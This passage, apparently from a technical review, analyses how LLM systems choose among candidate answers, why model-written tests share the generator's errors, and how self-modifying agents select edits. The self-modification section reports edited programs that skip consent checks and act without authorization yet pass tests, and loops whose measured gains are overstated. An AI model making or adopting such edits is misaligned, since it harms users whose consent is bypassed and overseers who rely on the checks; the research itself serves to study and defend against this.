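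The generator caused a smaller share of failures in other pools. With patches from Gemma-4-31B and a comparator-only selector, the system solved 61.0% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for an oracle selector. Selection errors made up about 35% of the failures.

With sixteen patches per task instead of eight, the oracle's result rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one more task. This plateau, too, could reflect either true blind spots or very low success rates. If the generator had a one in 840 chance per attempt on each of the 105 tasks left unsolved after eight patches, eight more attempts would solve one of them on average, and a thousand would solve about 70% of them. The measurements are therefore compatible with both a blind-spot floor of almost 21% and a floor of zero. For a developer who can run only sixteen attempts, the difference hardly matters, since the practical remedy in both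 cases is a better or different generator. Adding a second generator lowers the floor only if it can solve some tasks that the first never solves.

### Changing the selector's information

To test the selector alone, the researchers kept a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and varied the information given to the comparator. The system solved 67.0% of the tasks when the comparator had only the issue and the two patches, and 69.6% when it also had access to the code repository. Accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch rose from 54% to 59%, with ties counting as half. Because the patches were the same in both conditions, the oracle's result stayed at 79.2%, and the whole gain came from better selection.

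The paper reports this as a rise in recovery from 24% to 40%. Those percentages imply a baseline of about 63%, but elsewhere the paper gives the average success rate of the model's patches as 66.4%. With that baseline, recovery would rise from 5% to 25%. The 2.6-point improvement does not depend on the baseline, but the comparator remained weak even with the repository. A critic based on the same model did not help in this setting because it accepted 94% of the correct patches and 96% of the incorrect ones.

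A selector can also make the result worse. The task in CommonGen is to write a sentence that contains every word in a given set, and the generator's first sentence did so 80.5% of the time. Selection by critics and comparators lowered the success rate to 73.0%. The comparators' preferences did not match the benchmark's criterion. Critics alone left the rate almost unchanged, at 80.7%.

With the Gemma patches, the comparators beat a random pick by five points but did slightly worse than always choosing the shortest patch. That rule is not a safe substitute, though, because on patches from a different Qwen model it solved only 29.4% of the tasks, compared with 53.8% for a random pick. An exact check is better where one exists. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, a simple program that checks whether a plan works matched the language-model judges at 99.0%, and the whole system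 used about a sixth as many tokens.

### How other studies divide the failures

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, also find that most failures come from the generator. In their method, five verifiers each compare two solutions on a different aspect, such as logical soundness, and the majority decides which solution advances in a knockout tournament. The verifiers run on smaller models than the generators. They tested the method on 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult academic questions. The table compares their results for pools of 16 with the SWE-bench result for pools of eight. The last column gives the selector's success rate on pools with at least one correct candidate.

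| Task and generator | Solved | No correct candidate | Correct candidate missed | Success when possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 nano | 76.4% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 97% |
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% | 97% |
| HMMT, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% | 90% |
| HLE, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 79% |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% | 55% |

The generator's share of failures is a poor measure of the selector's quality. With GPT-5.2 on HLE, 85% of failures came from pools without a correct answer, nearly the same share as on SWE-bench, but the selector succeeded in only 55% of the pools that had one. The generator's share was high because the questions were so hard that most pools contained no correct answer. The 55% may understate the selector's ability, because a multiple-choice pool can contain the right letter reached by luck through faulty reasoning.

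The tournament's good result on HMMT probably depended on pools that held several correct solutions. When the verifiers compared a correct GPT-5.2 solution with an incorrect one, they chose the correct one 83% of the time. At that rate, a lone correct solution among 16 would win all four of its matches only about 47% of the time. The actual success rate of 97% therefore suggests that pools with any correct solution usually held more than one. Guan and Du give a similar explanation for why the order of the matches made little difference to their results. Selection is therefore least reliable when the generator rarely succeeds, which is also when a larger pool could help most.

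The generator was also a major obstacle in code generation. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) generated up to 500 programs per problem and selected among them with tests the model wrote. For 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, none of the 500 programs was correct.

The study divides selection errors into two types. In a test-discrimination failure, a correct and an incorrect program give the same results on all the tests, so no rule based on those results can separate them. In an aggregation failure, the tests do separate the programs, but the selection rule picks the wrong one. Across the benchmarks, test-discrimination failures accounted for losses of 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points, and aggregation failures for 4.3 to 7.7. On BigCodeBench, which asks for programs that combine many library functions, uninformative tests were the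 main limit. Tests can also share the programs' errors if both rest on the same misreading of the task.

Galanti and colleagues also show that a weaker generator is often less reliable without having many more blind spots. On BigCodeBench, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 8.7 percentage points fewer tasks in one attempt than a related model with 32 billion. Within 50 attempts, the gap was only 1.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, however, the smaller model was still 5.7 points behind after 50 attempts, so the larger model solved some tasks that the smaller one missed.

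### Why selection failed more often in a search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the opposite balance. They studied beam search, which selects among partial solutions while the generator is still writing. The generator proposes several versions of the next step, a trained verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. In the configuration they analysed, eight of the 64 partial solutions survived each step.

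Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark. In these cases, the verifier at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. To identify these partial solutions, the researchers had the generator complete each candidate several times and checked whether any completion was correct.

These errors made the search scale badly as the number of solutions grew. The researchers compared it with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, search with one type of verifier was 7.0 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution, but 23.9 points behind when each produced 32. When the training data left out problems of that difficulty, search was only 1.2 points ahead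 with one solution and 32.8 points behind with 32.

The comparison doesn't involve choosing a final answer, so the deficit comes entirely from the pruning. When scoring errors lead the verifier to discard every viable partial solution, the generator can no longer reach a correct answer, which reduces coverage.

The studies disagree partly because a selector of finished patches makes one decision per task, while a search makes one at every step. If each step keeps a viable partial solution with probability 95%, independently of the others, a ten-step search succeeds only about 60% of the time. This compounding is why Sunkaraneni and colleagues' bound grows with the number of decisions.

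Partial solutions are also harder to judge. Telling whether a half-filled sudoku can still be completed is much harder than checking a finished one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that even when finished answers are easy to check, deciding whether a step keeps a solution viable can be NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Yu and colleagues provide some experimental support. When they had the generator finish each partial solution once and gave the verifier the complete version to score, selection kept a viable candidate 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points more often.

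How failures were counted also matters. The search had 64 candidates per step and up to 16 attempts to complete each one, so it rarely ran out of viable partial solutions as the researchers defined them. Generator failures were therefore bound to be less common than in a pool of eight finished patches. The verifiers in the 2025 study were also much weaker than the judges in the 2026 studies, being fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. None of the studies varied these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

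Yu and colleagues improved the search by drawing partial solutions at random, with probabilities that increased with the score, instead of always keeping the top-scoring ones. This raised the rate of successful selection by up to 11.8 percentage points, with the largest gains on unfamiliar types of problem. Like soft best-of-N, the method limits the damage from an unreliable score.

### Correct answers that the selector cannot use

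*Correct but Unselectable* argues that counting correct candidates from small language models can overstate how many a selector can use, because these models often stop before the final answer or give it in the wrong form. The paper defines selectable coverage as the share of questions with at least one candidate that is correct, readable by the answer-extraction program, in the required form, and free of leftover text that might confuse the selector.

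Extraction errors can have a very large effect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the extraction program at first looked for numbers when the answers were letters. Final accuracy was 1.0%, and only 3.7% of the pools appeared to contain a correct answer. Rereading the same candidates with a program that looked for letters raised these figures to 23.6% and 40.7%.

The paper's remedy repairs the candidates and leaves the selector unchanged. It completes unfinished answers, converts them to the required form, and removes duplicates and stray text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, this raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%. Both results are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the low starting point reflects unreadable answers more than scientific knowledge. The repair also had the generator write four additional completions per question,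 so some of the improvement may come from new answers rather than from making existing ones usable.

Better coverage did not always improve the final choice. On MMLU-Pro, the repair raised the share of pools with a correct answer from 40.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points with a selector trained only on school mathematics. With selectors trained for the target task, the same kind of repair improved accuracy on held-out MMLU-Pro questions by 1.4 points.

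Increasing the pool size alone had a similar effect on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. When the system kept 16 candidates instead of eight, the share of pools with a correct answer rose from 63.9% to 82.5%. But the selector's success rate on such pools fell from 56.8% to 40.0%, because the larger pools also contained more wrong answers that it ranked above the correct ones. Final accuracy dropped from 36.3% to 33.0%.

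Preventing format errors can be simpler than repairing them. In a separate comparison on GPQA, forcing the generator to use the required format gave 29.8% accuracy, compared with 23.2% for the repair method. Using both gave 28.8%.

Format errors also make it harder to tell which stage failed. In one of Galanti and colleagues' LiveCodeBench experiments, Qwen3.6-27B put its program in the required code block in only about a quarter of its attempts. For 93 of the 175 tasks, it produced no correctly formatted program in 50 attempts. The evaluation counts these tasks as having no correct candidate, even if some of the rejected text contained working code. A developer might then buy a larger model when clearer formatting instructions would have been enough.

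## Code chosen by tests that share the generator's mistakes

Many systems run candidate programs on a set of tests and return one that passes. But a test covers only the inputs its writer thought of, and in an automated system the writer is often the model that wrote the program. If that model misunderstands the task in the same way when writing both, a wrong program can pass every test.

### How often an accepted program is correct

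Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a task is correct. The true acceptance rate $t$ is the probability that the tests accept a correct program, and the false acceptance rate $f$ is the probability that they accept a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and both wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct, is therefore

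$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

If $p=0.10$, $t=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, then out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 95 of those pass, while 900 are wrong and 45 of those pass. The precision is 95/140, or about 68%. Further attempts at the same task add correct and wrong programs to the accepted set in the same proportion, so the precision stays at 68%.

More attempts do make it more likely that the system has a program to return. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact probability of returning a correct program when the selector picks at random among the accepted ones and returns nothing if there are none. This probability is the precision times $1-(1-s)^N$, where $s = pt+(1-p)f$ is the chance that an attempt is accepted. In the example, the system succeeds 9.5% of the time with one attempt, 53% with ten and 67% with thirty, but no number of attempts can raise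 this above 68%. Cutting $f$ to 0.005 would raise that limit to 95%, whereas tests that accepted every correct program would raise it only to 69%.

Tests give the same full score to correct programs and to wrong ones that pass, unlike a selector that always ranks faulty candidates first. A larger pool therefore doesn't change the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those that pass on a given task.

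### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued early on that false acceptances cap what repeated attempts can achieve. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original human-written tests as the selector and much larger test suites to determine which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the share of a weak model's accepted programs that are correct, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it gets. This was true of many of the weaker models when compared with GPT-4o.

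Precision is constant within a task, but across a whole benchmark it falls as attempts increase, because the system accepts programs for the easy tasks first and later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 per attempt and the other 42% with probability 0.13, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision is then 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. After one attempt, the system returns a correct program for 56% of tasks and a wrong one for 11%. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 72% and 28%.

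The extra attempts may not be worthwhile, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the average value per task in this example drops from +0.12 with one attempt to −0.42 with unlimited attempts. In the experiments at that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested.

Later work generalized the argument. Iyengar's formula also covers several generators that fail on the same problems. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that a verifier's ROC curve determines accuracy on each problem, both for best-of-N and for sampling until a candidate is accepted. The curve plots $t$ against $f$ as the acceptance threshold changes. Stroebl and colleagues had left open what happens when a model writes the tests.

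### A false premise that reaches both stages

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, studied tests that share the generator's mistakes by planting an error in the task description. They added a sentence stating that the input sequence was already sorted (for HumanEval+ and MBPP) or that no input was larger than 100 (for LiveCodeBench). The hidden tests stayed the same and included inputs that broke the premise. A control version of each prompt contained a harmless extra sentence instead.

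The generator wrote 64 programs from each prompt. A language model given the same prompt wrote the tests, and the selector returned the program that passed the largest share of them. The table shows three of the eleven combinations of model and benchmark. Percentages before the arrow are for the original prompt, and those after it are for the false premise. The last column counts tasks where at least one of the 64 programs was correct but the selector returned a wrong one.

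| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Selected from 64 | Oracle choice | Correct program missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, HumanEval+ | 83.7 → 69.4 | 85.8 → 72.0 | 90.5 → 84.0 | 4.7 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-7B, HumanEval+ | 78.0 → 70.4 | 82.1 → 77.0 | 94.5 → 89.9 | 12.4 → 12.8 |
| Qwen-32B, MBPP | 70.6 → 58.5 | 74.7 → 68.7 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 4.0 → 10.0 |

Accuracy after selection fell in all eleven combinations, by 8.4 percentage points overall. Cases where selection missed a correct program in the pool rose by 4.3 points, so about half of the loss came from selection and the rest from pools without a correct program. The split varied a lot, with selection accounting for the whole loss for Qwen-32B on MBPP and almost none of it for Qwen-7B on HumanEval+. The rise in missed programs was clear in the combined data but statistically significant in only four individual combinations.

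The false premise also changed the tests. With the original HumanEval+ prompts, 40.6% of the list inputs in Qwen-32B's tests were unsorted. The false premise cut this share to 21.8%, while the harmless sentence left it nearly unchanged at 41.8%.

To isolate the effect on selection, He and colleagues kept the programs that Qwen-7B had written under the false premise and removed the premise only from the test writer's prompt. The share of tasks in which selection missed a correct program fell by 2.9 percentage points when Qwen-7B wrote the tests, 7.9 when Qwen-32B did and 4.3 when GPT-4o-mini did. Because the programs were identical, the premise must have caused some of the misses through the tests. GPT-4o-mini comes from a different developer than Qwen-7B, so using a different model family did not prevent these misses when both models' prompts contained the same false premise.

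One HumanEval task shows how a wrong program gets selected. The task is to decide whether exchanging elements between two lists of numbers can make every number in the first list even. This is possible if the second list has at least as many even numbers as the first has odd ones.

1. The false premise tells the generator that the input is sorted.
2. One candidate looks for the first even number in the second list and assumes that everything after it is even too.
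3. The model-written tests contain no list in which odd numbers follow an even one in a way that would expose this shortcut.
4. The shortcut therefore scores higher than another program in the pool, which checks every element and is correct.
5. The selector returns the shortcut, and it fails the hidden tests.

However, the shortcut is wrong even for sorted lists, because sorting by size doesn't group even numbers together. With [1, 3, 5] and [2, 3, 5], it would count three even numbers in the second list when there is only one. A test using sorted lists could have caught the error, so the example is better evidence of a shared oversight than of the assumption that lists are sorted ruling out the necessary test.

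One could also reasonably object to the design, because a guarantee about the input is part of a specification, and a programmer who trusted it could write the same "wrong" program. The test-writing prompt even told the model to stay within the constraints stated in the task, so some of the drop in unsorted inputs came from following that instruction. The experiment shows how an error in the instructions affects a system whose two stages both rely on them, but it doesn't measure how often real instructions contain such errors.

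Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helped. Increasing their number from 5 to 30 left the rate of missed programs unchanged for Qwen-7B on HumanEval+ and lowered it by 2.6 points on MBPP. Changing the selection rule helped more. He and colleagues added programs generated with instructions to avoid convenient assumptions on tasks flagged as risky. Choosing from this larger pool with the original tests raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on HumanEval+ by only 0.7 points. Preferring the new programs in near-ties raised it by 4.1 points, and having GPT-4o-mini review the code for unjustified assumptions raised it by 4.7.

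These gains probably overstate what a developer could expect. The new programs came from prompts without the false sentence, and a developer who had made the mistake would have no such prompt. On LiveCodeBench, the best version of the reviewer gained between 0 and 1.4 points.

### Shared mistakes without a planted error

Models can also pass their own mistakes on to their tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models and asked the same models for tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the request followed the faulty program in the same conversation, and 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation. In both conditions the tests ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average, so lines the tests didn't reach do not explain the difference.

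Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers kept the hardest fault to detect for each task. The results also can't show how many of the remaining 75% of faults went undetected because the model misunderstood the task twice, and how many were just hard to detect. But they show that hiding the program from the test writer is an easy way to improve detection. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found a similar effect. Of the tests that models wrote after seeing buggy code, 3.84% confirmed the bug and only 2.98% exposed it.

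Models that judge answers without running anything also tend to share the generator's errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the analysis controlled for lenient judges and for errors that everyone found convincing.

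*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models as judges on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. Accuracy improved most when a model from another family checked the answers, and least when a model checked its own. Shared errors may not be the only reason. In 96% of their outputs, the Qwen3 models had already checked their work while solving the problem, which left less for a second check to find.

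### Why repeated checks stop helping

If every wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing each check, one check lets through 5% of wrong programs and two let through 0.25%. If the same 5% always pass and the others never do, the second check removes nothing more. When 10% of candidates are correct ($p=0.10$) and no correct program is rejected, precision after one check is 69% in both cases. A second check raises it to 98% in the first case and leaves it at 69% in the second.

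Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the range between these extremes for systems that return an answer only if all $k$ checks accept it. Each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check. If the checks never reject correct answers, then

$$\text{precision after } k \text{ checks} = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]},$$

where the average runs over the generator's wrong answers. The first checks remove the errors that are easy to detect. Those that survive are the ones with a high $\alpha$, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. If a fraction $w$ of the wrong answers always passes, $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ never falls below $w$, and precision can't exceed $p/(p+(1-p)w)$. With $p=0.5$ and $w=0.1$, the ceiling is 91%.

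Even without such a ceiling, assuming independence can greatly underestimate the error rate. In one of Han's examples, half of the initial answers are correct, a check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, about six in a million returned answers would be wrong after ten checks. In the model, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many.

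Extra checks can lower precision if correct answers also differ in how easily they pass. In another example, precision rises to 79% after five checks but falls to 62% after twenty, because the later checks remove correct answers faster than they remove the remaining errors.

These results come from mathematics and simulation. Han assumes that the verdicts on an answer are independent once its $\alpha$ is fixed, and chose the distributions in the examples. The proposed estimates recover the values put into the simulations, but Han had not yet measured the correlation for a real generator and verifier.

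Iyengar's analysis of existing data comes closer to such a measurement. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine barely helped, because it raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% as well as the rate for correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On the GPQA science questions, the same vote cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The judges therefore share errors, but the extent depends on the task. These were majority votes, so they don't directly test Han's results for unanimous checks.

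### Testing a verifier on its own generator's errors

A test suite's false acceptance rate depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A developer who had measured the tests on the weaker model's errors would have underestimated the rate for GPT-4o about twentyfold.

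This can be consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that false positives were more common for weaker models, because they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept every correct program. The precision formula then gives 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one, because the strong model makes far fewer errors, even though they are harder to catch.

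A useful evaluation therefore starts with the generator's own wrong answers to problems with known solutions, and counts how many the verifier accepts. Han shows that two verdicts per wrong answer are enough to estimate their correlation. Finding the ceiling takes many more. In simulation, five verdicts per wrong answer were hardly enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty were enough. The correct answers must also come from a more reliable source than the verifier. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them, every false acceptance would have counted as a success.

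The measurement can also go out of date when the generator changes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that training a model on corrections from a fixed verifier removes only the errors the verifier detects. If the model is also trained on accepted answers, it would learn to repeat the undetected errors.

### Do independent or executable checks solve the problem?

Running a program reliably shows what it does on a particular input, but someone still has to choose that input and know the right output. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites for model-written code detected at most about 30% of the faults, even when the models had inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. Tests written by people are independent of the model but can still be incomplete, as the false acceptances on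 HumanEval show.

Checks against a known answer are much better at keeping errors out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. These checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers. They reject 7% to 14% of them, often because of notation or formatting, which mostly leads to extra attempts. But the known answers can themselves be wrong, and the review reports errors affecting 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. A deployed system also usually has no known answer to compare with.

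The counterargument is strongest for formal proofs. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so $f$ is zero, precision is 100%, and more attempts can only help. A shared mistake can then enter only if the formal statement doesn't express what the user meant. Most software has no complete formal statement, so developers have to choose between imperfect checks. Using a second model family or a fresh conversation can reduce shared errors, but catching an error in the task description requires information from outside it.

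## Agents that select their own modifications

Some agents improve by rewriting parts of themselves, such as their code, prompts or stored instructions. A language model, the generator, proposes edits, tests screen them, and a selector decides which version runs next. The selector can be as simple as a rule that picks the cheapest version that passes the tests. Its choice has lasting effects because the selected version handles later requests and usually becomes the starting point for the next edits.

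*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this loop with small programs that must check permission before they act. In one of the four task families, a program may act only if a simulated user has agreed and has not withdrawn consent. Asking the user costs 12 units, and carrying out the action costs one. Under the main instructions, the editing model must lower the cost without weakening any rule. The loop always starts with a correct program, called the founder. In each generation, the pool consists of the current program, called the incumbent, and two proposed edits. The tests remove the programs that fail, and the remaining program with the lowest cost runs next.

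An obvious way for a program to save money is to ask for the user's consent once and remember it. In one recorded case, a program received four requests, and the user withdrew consent after the second. The program asked once and acted four times, twice without authorization, at a cost of 16 units. A repaired version asked four times and acted twice, at a cost of 50 units. A selector that ranks by cost would choose the unsafe version unless the tests rejected it.

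### How an unsafe edit gets past the tests

The full public test suite has 24 probes, each a sequence of requests mixed with changes such as a withdrawal of consent. A separate hidden suite measures whether the selected program is safe, meaning that it takes no unauthorized action. To study the effect of test coverage, Zhang and colleagues froze 432 pools, with each program's cost and test results. They calculated how often selection would choose an unsafe program if the tests used only $K$ of the 24 probes, drawn at random.

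An edit that fails $F$ of the 24 probes passes if the draw happens to avoid all of them, so

$$P(\text{edit passes}) = \binom{24-F}{K}\bigg/\binom{24}{K}.$$

For an edit that fails three probes and a test with eight, this is

$$\binom{21}{8}\bigg/\binom{24}{8} = \frac{16\cdot 15\cdot 14}{24\cdot 23\cdot 22} \approx 28\%.$$

| Probes the edit fails | K=4 | K=8 | K=12 | K=16 | K=24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
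| 1 | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 56% | 28% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| 6 | 29% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0% |

The selector determines how often the system chooses an edit that passes. Suppose the other two programs in the pool are safe and always pass. If the unsafe edit is the cheapest, the system picks it whenever it passes, which is 28% of the time. A selector that chose at random among the passing programs would pick it only about 9% of the time. Now suppose that both edits are unsafe and cheaper than the incumbent, and that each fails three probes. If they fail the same three, the chance of an unsafe choice is still 28%, but it rises to 49% if they fail different ones, because the tests then have to catch each edit separately.

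The loop's test schedule can miss bad edits that randomly drawn probes would usually catch. In most conditions, the first three generations were tested on only 12 probes, which came from four of the suite's eight categories and left out those for state updates and the order of operations. An edit that fails three probes, all in the missing categories, would always pass this test, but it would pass 12 probes drawn at random from the full suite only 11% of the time. The filter gap therefore depends on which situations the probes cover as well as how many there are.

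### When every candidate fails

With all 24 probes, selection chose a safe program in 96.8% of the 432 pools. The unsafe choices all came from 25 pools in which the incumbent and both edits failed the tests. When that happened, the loop's rule was to keep the incumbent. Fourteen of those incumbents were unsafe, and the other 11 had different errors. More tests could not have helped, because the existing ones had already found the faults. The editing model had not proposed a working repair, which is a coverage gap, and the rule let the faulty program keep running.

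Zhang and colleagues compared this with a fallback rule that restores the founder whenever nothing passes. With that rule, all 432 choices were safe and correct, but the result depends on a founder known to be correct. The 14 unsafe pools came from only three sequences of edits, all by the model Qwen3 Coder. They are therefore repeated observations of a few failures, and the 3.2% is a poor estimate of how often such failures occur.

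A larger follow-up showed the same pattern. Across 198 sequences of 12 generations, the loop selected an unsafe program 346 times after the full test suite came into use. Each time, all three candidates had failed and the loop had kept its existing code. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of these cases, but the loop can get stuck with other models too. In a sequence from the main study, Devstral 2 produced a program that cut routine costs from 1,584 units to 396 and took 15 unauthorized actions on the hidden tests. The loop adopted it in the third generation and was still running it in the twelfth, although it had failed the full suite since the fourth.

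The choice of which program to edit also affected recovery. After six generations, 14 of 42 failed programs were still unsafe when the editor worked from the current version, compared with only one when it worked from the founder. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as editors, nearly all the programs recovered either way. Even then, the fallback rule helped by keeping the faulty program from running while the editor repaired it.

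A fallback program must pass the current tests, since a program that was once safe can become unsafe when the rules change. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a new way for permission to lapse. Of 72 programs that were the latest to pass the old full suite, 20 were unsafe under the new rules. Some search systems keep an archive of earlier programs with their scores, which can become out of date. Selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 such archives, although each of the 22 also contained a correct alternative. Retesting the archived programs removed all 22 failures on the main suite and reduced unsafe choices on independently written tests from 25 to three. If no archived program passes, the remaining safe option is to pause until the editor produces one that does.

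When the loop could return only to earlier programs that still passed, all 288 final programs in the main study were correct, and they cost an average of 43.5% less to run than their founders. Cost-cutting without this safeguard saved 60.9%, but only 193 of the final programs were correct. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which is greater than the savings if each version handles little work.

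### Did cost ranking favour unsafe edits?

In the follow-up, 83 of 88 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one reduced costs, and the other five left them unchanged. This figure means little without the same figure for changes that produced a safe program. Most of these sequences used cost ranking, which never replaces a passing incumbent with a more expensive program, so nearly all of those changes could have reduced costs as well.

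A better test varies only the ranking. On the consent task, Zhang and colleagues compared cost ranking with a neutral rule that ignored cost. They ran each rule from six starting points for every combination of three editing models and two sets of instructions, which gave 36 sequences per rule. The table combines the results.

| Ranking | Ever unsafe | Unsafe at the end | Unsafe generations, of 432 |
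|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 141 |
| Cost | 22 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 149 |

Cost ranking did not change the number of programs that were unsafe at the end. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it may have made temporary failures slightly more common: 10 of 12 sequences became unsafe at some point, compared with 7 of 12 under neutral ranking, but the samples are too small to be sure. With Qwen3 Coder, every sequence became unsafe under both rankings, probably because the model proposed unsafe edits so often that few safe ones were available. With GPT-5.6 Sol, no sequence ever became unsafe, and under cost-cutting instructions cost ranking raised the average saving from 40% to 76%.

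The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that cost ranking failed to exclude unsafe edits. Unsafe shortcuts often had low costs, but so did some safe improvements, and the selector had no information to tell them apart once both had passed the tests. Researchers could make a more precise comparison by ranking the same programs from the 432 frozen pools both by cost and at random for every $K$, so that any difference in unsafe choices would come from the ranking alone.

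An objective can also be too narrow if it measures only the problem that prompted the change. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes new rules for itself after a failure. The system replays up to three failed cases and two cases with results worth protecting, and keeps a rule only if it helps with the failure and does no measurable harm elsewhere. Of 383 rules it rejected after such replays, 211 (55%) had fixed the original problem but made a protected case worse. A selector that checked only the original problem would have kept all 211. Some of the apparent harm may be chance, because agents behave differently from run to run, and the researchers did not measure how often a repeated replay would give the same result. The system can also miss real harm, because it replays only two protected cases per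 round.

### How much of a measured gain is real

Many self-improvement loops choose the edit with the best average score on a small set of tasks and keep it if it beats the current version. This invites the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring option tends to be overrated. Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop scored them on a reused set of 16 to 256 items. Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 separate items.

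After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites by the main models improved on the incumbent. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the best rewrite's measured advantage over the average rewrite in its generation was real. In the study's model, the expected share has the same form as the fraction in regressional Goodhart,

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2},$$

where $s$ is the spread of the rewrites' true effects and $e$ is the measurement noise specific to each rewrite, which is larger for a small test set.

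Accepting only changes with a measured gain makes the overstatement worse when most changes are harmful. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by five points, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of five points. The edit shows a gain only if the error exceeds five points, which happens about 16% of the time. The error then averages 7.6 points, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points for an edit that lowers accuracy by five. The loop's record of accepted edits is therefore biased, even though the measurement is unbiased over all edits.

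To test this in complete runs, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran loops in four settings with eight random seeds each. The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions into 50 types) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types). When the loops used 16 selection items, their final measured scores overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the overstatement shrank to between 1 and 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the measured score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting level, a drop well within the margin of error.

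More items improved the agents themselves only on some tasks. On TREC, the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but on GSM8K there was no clear improvement. Existing prompt-optimization tools also overstate progress. GEPA, which rewrites prompts after examining their failures, started from a strong prompt and used 16 validation items to choose among its rewrites. Its validation scores implied gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

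### Stricter rules for accepting changes

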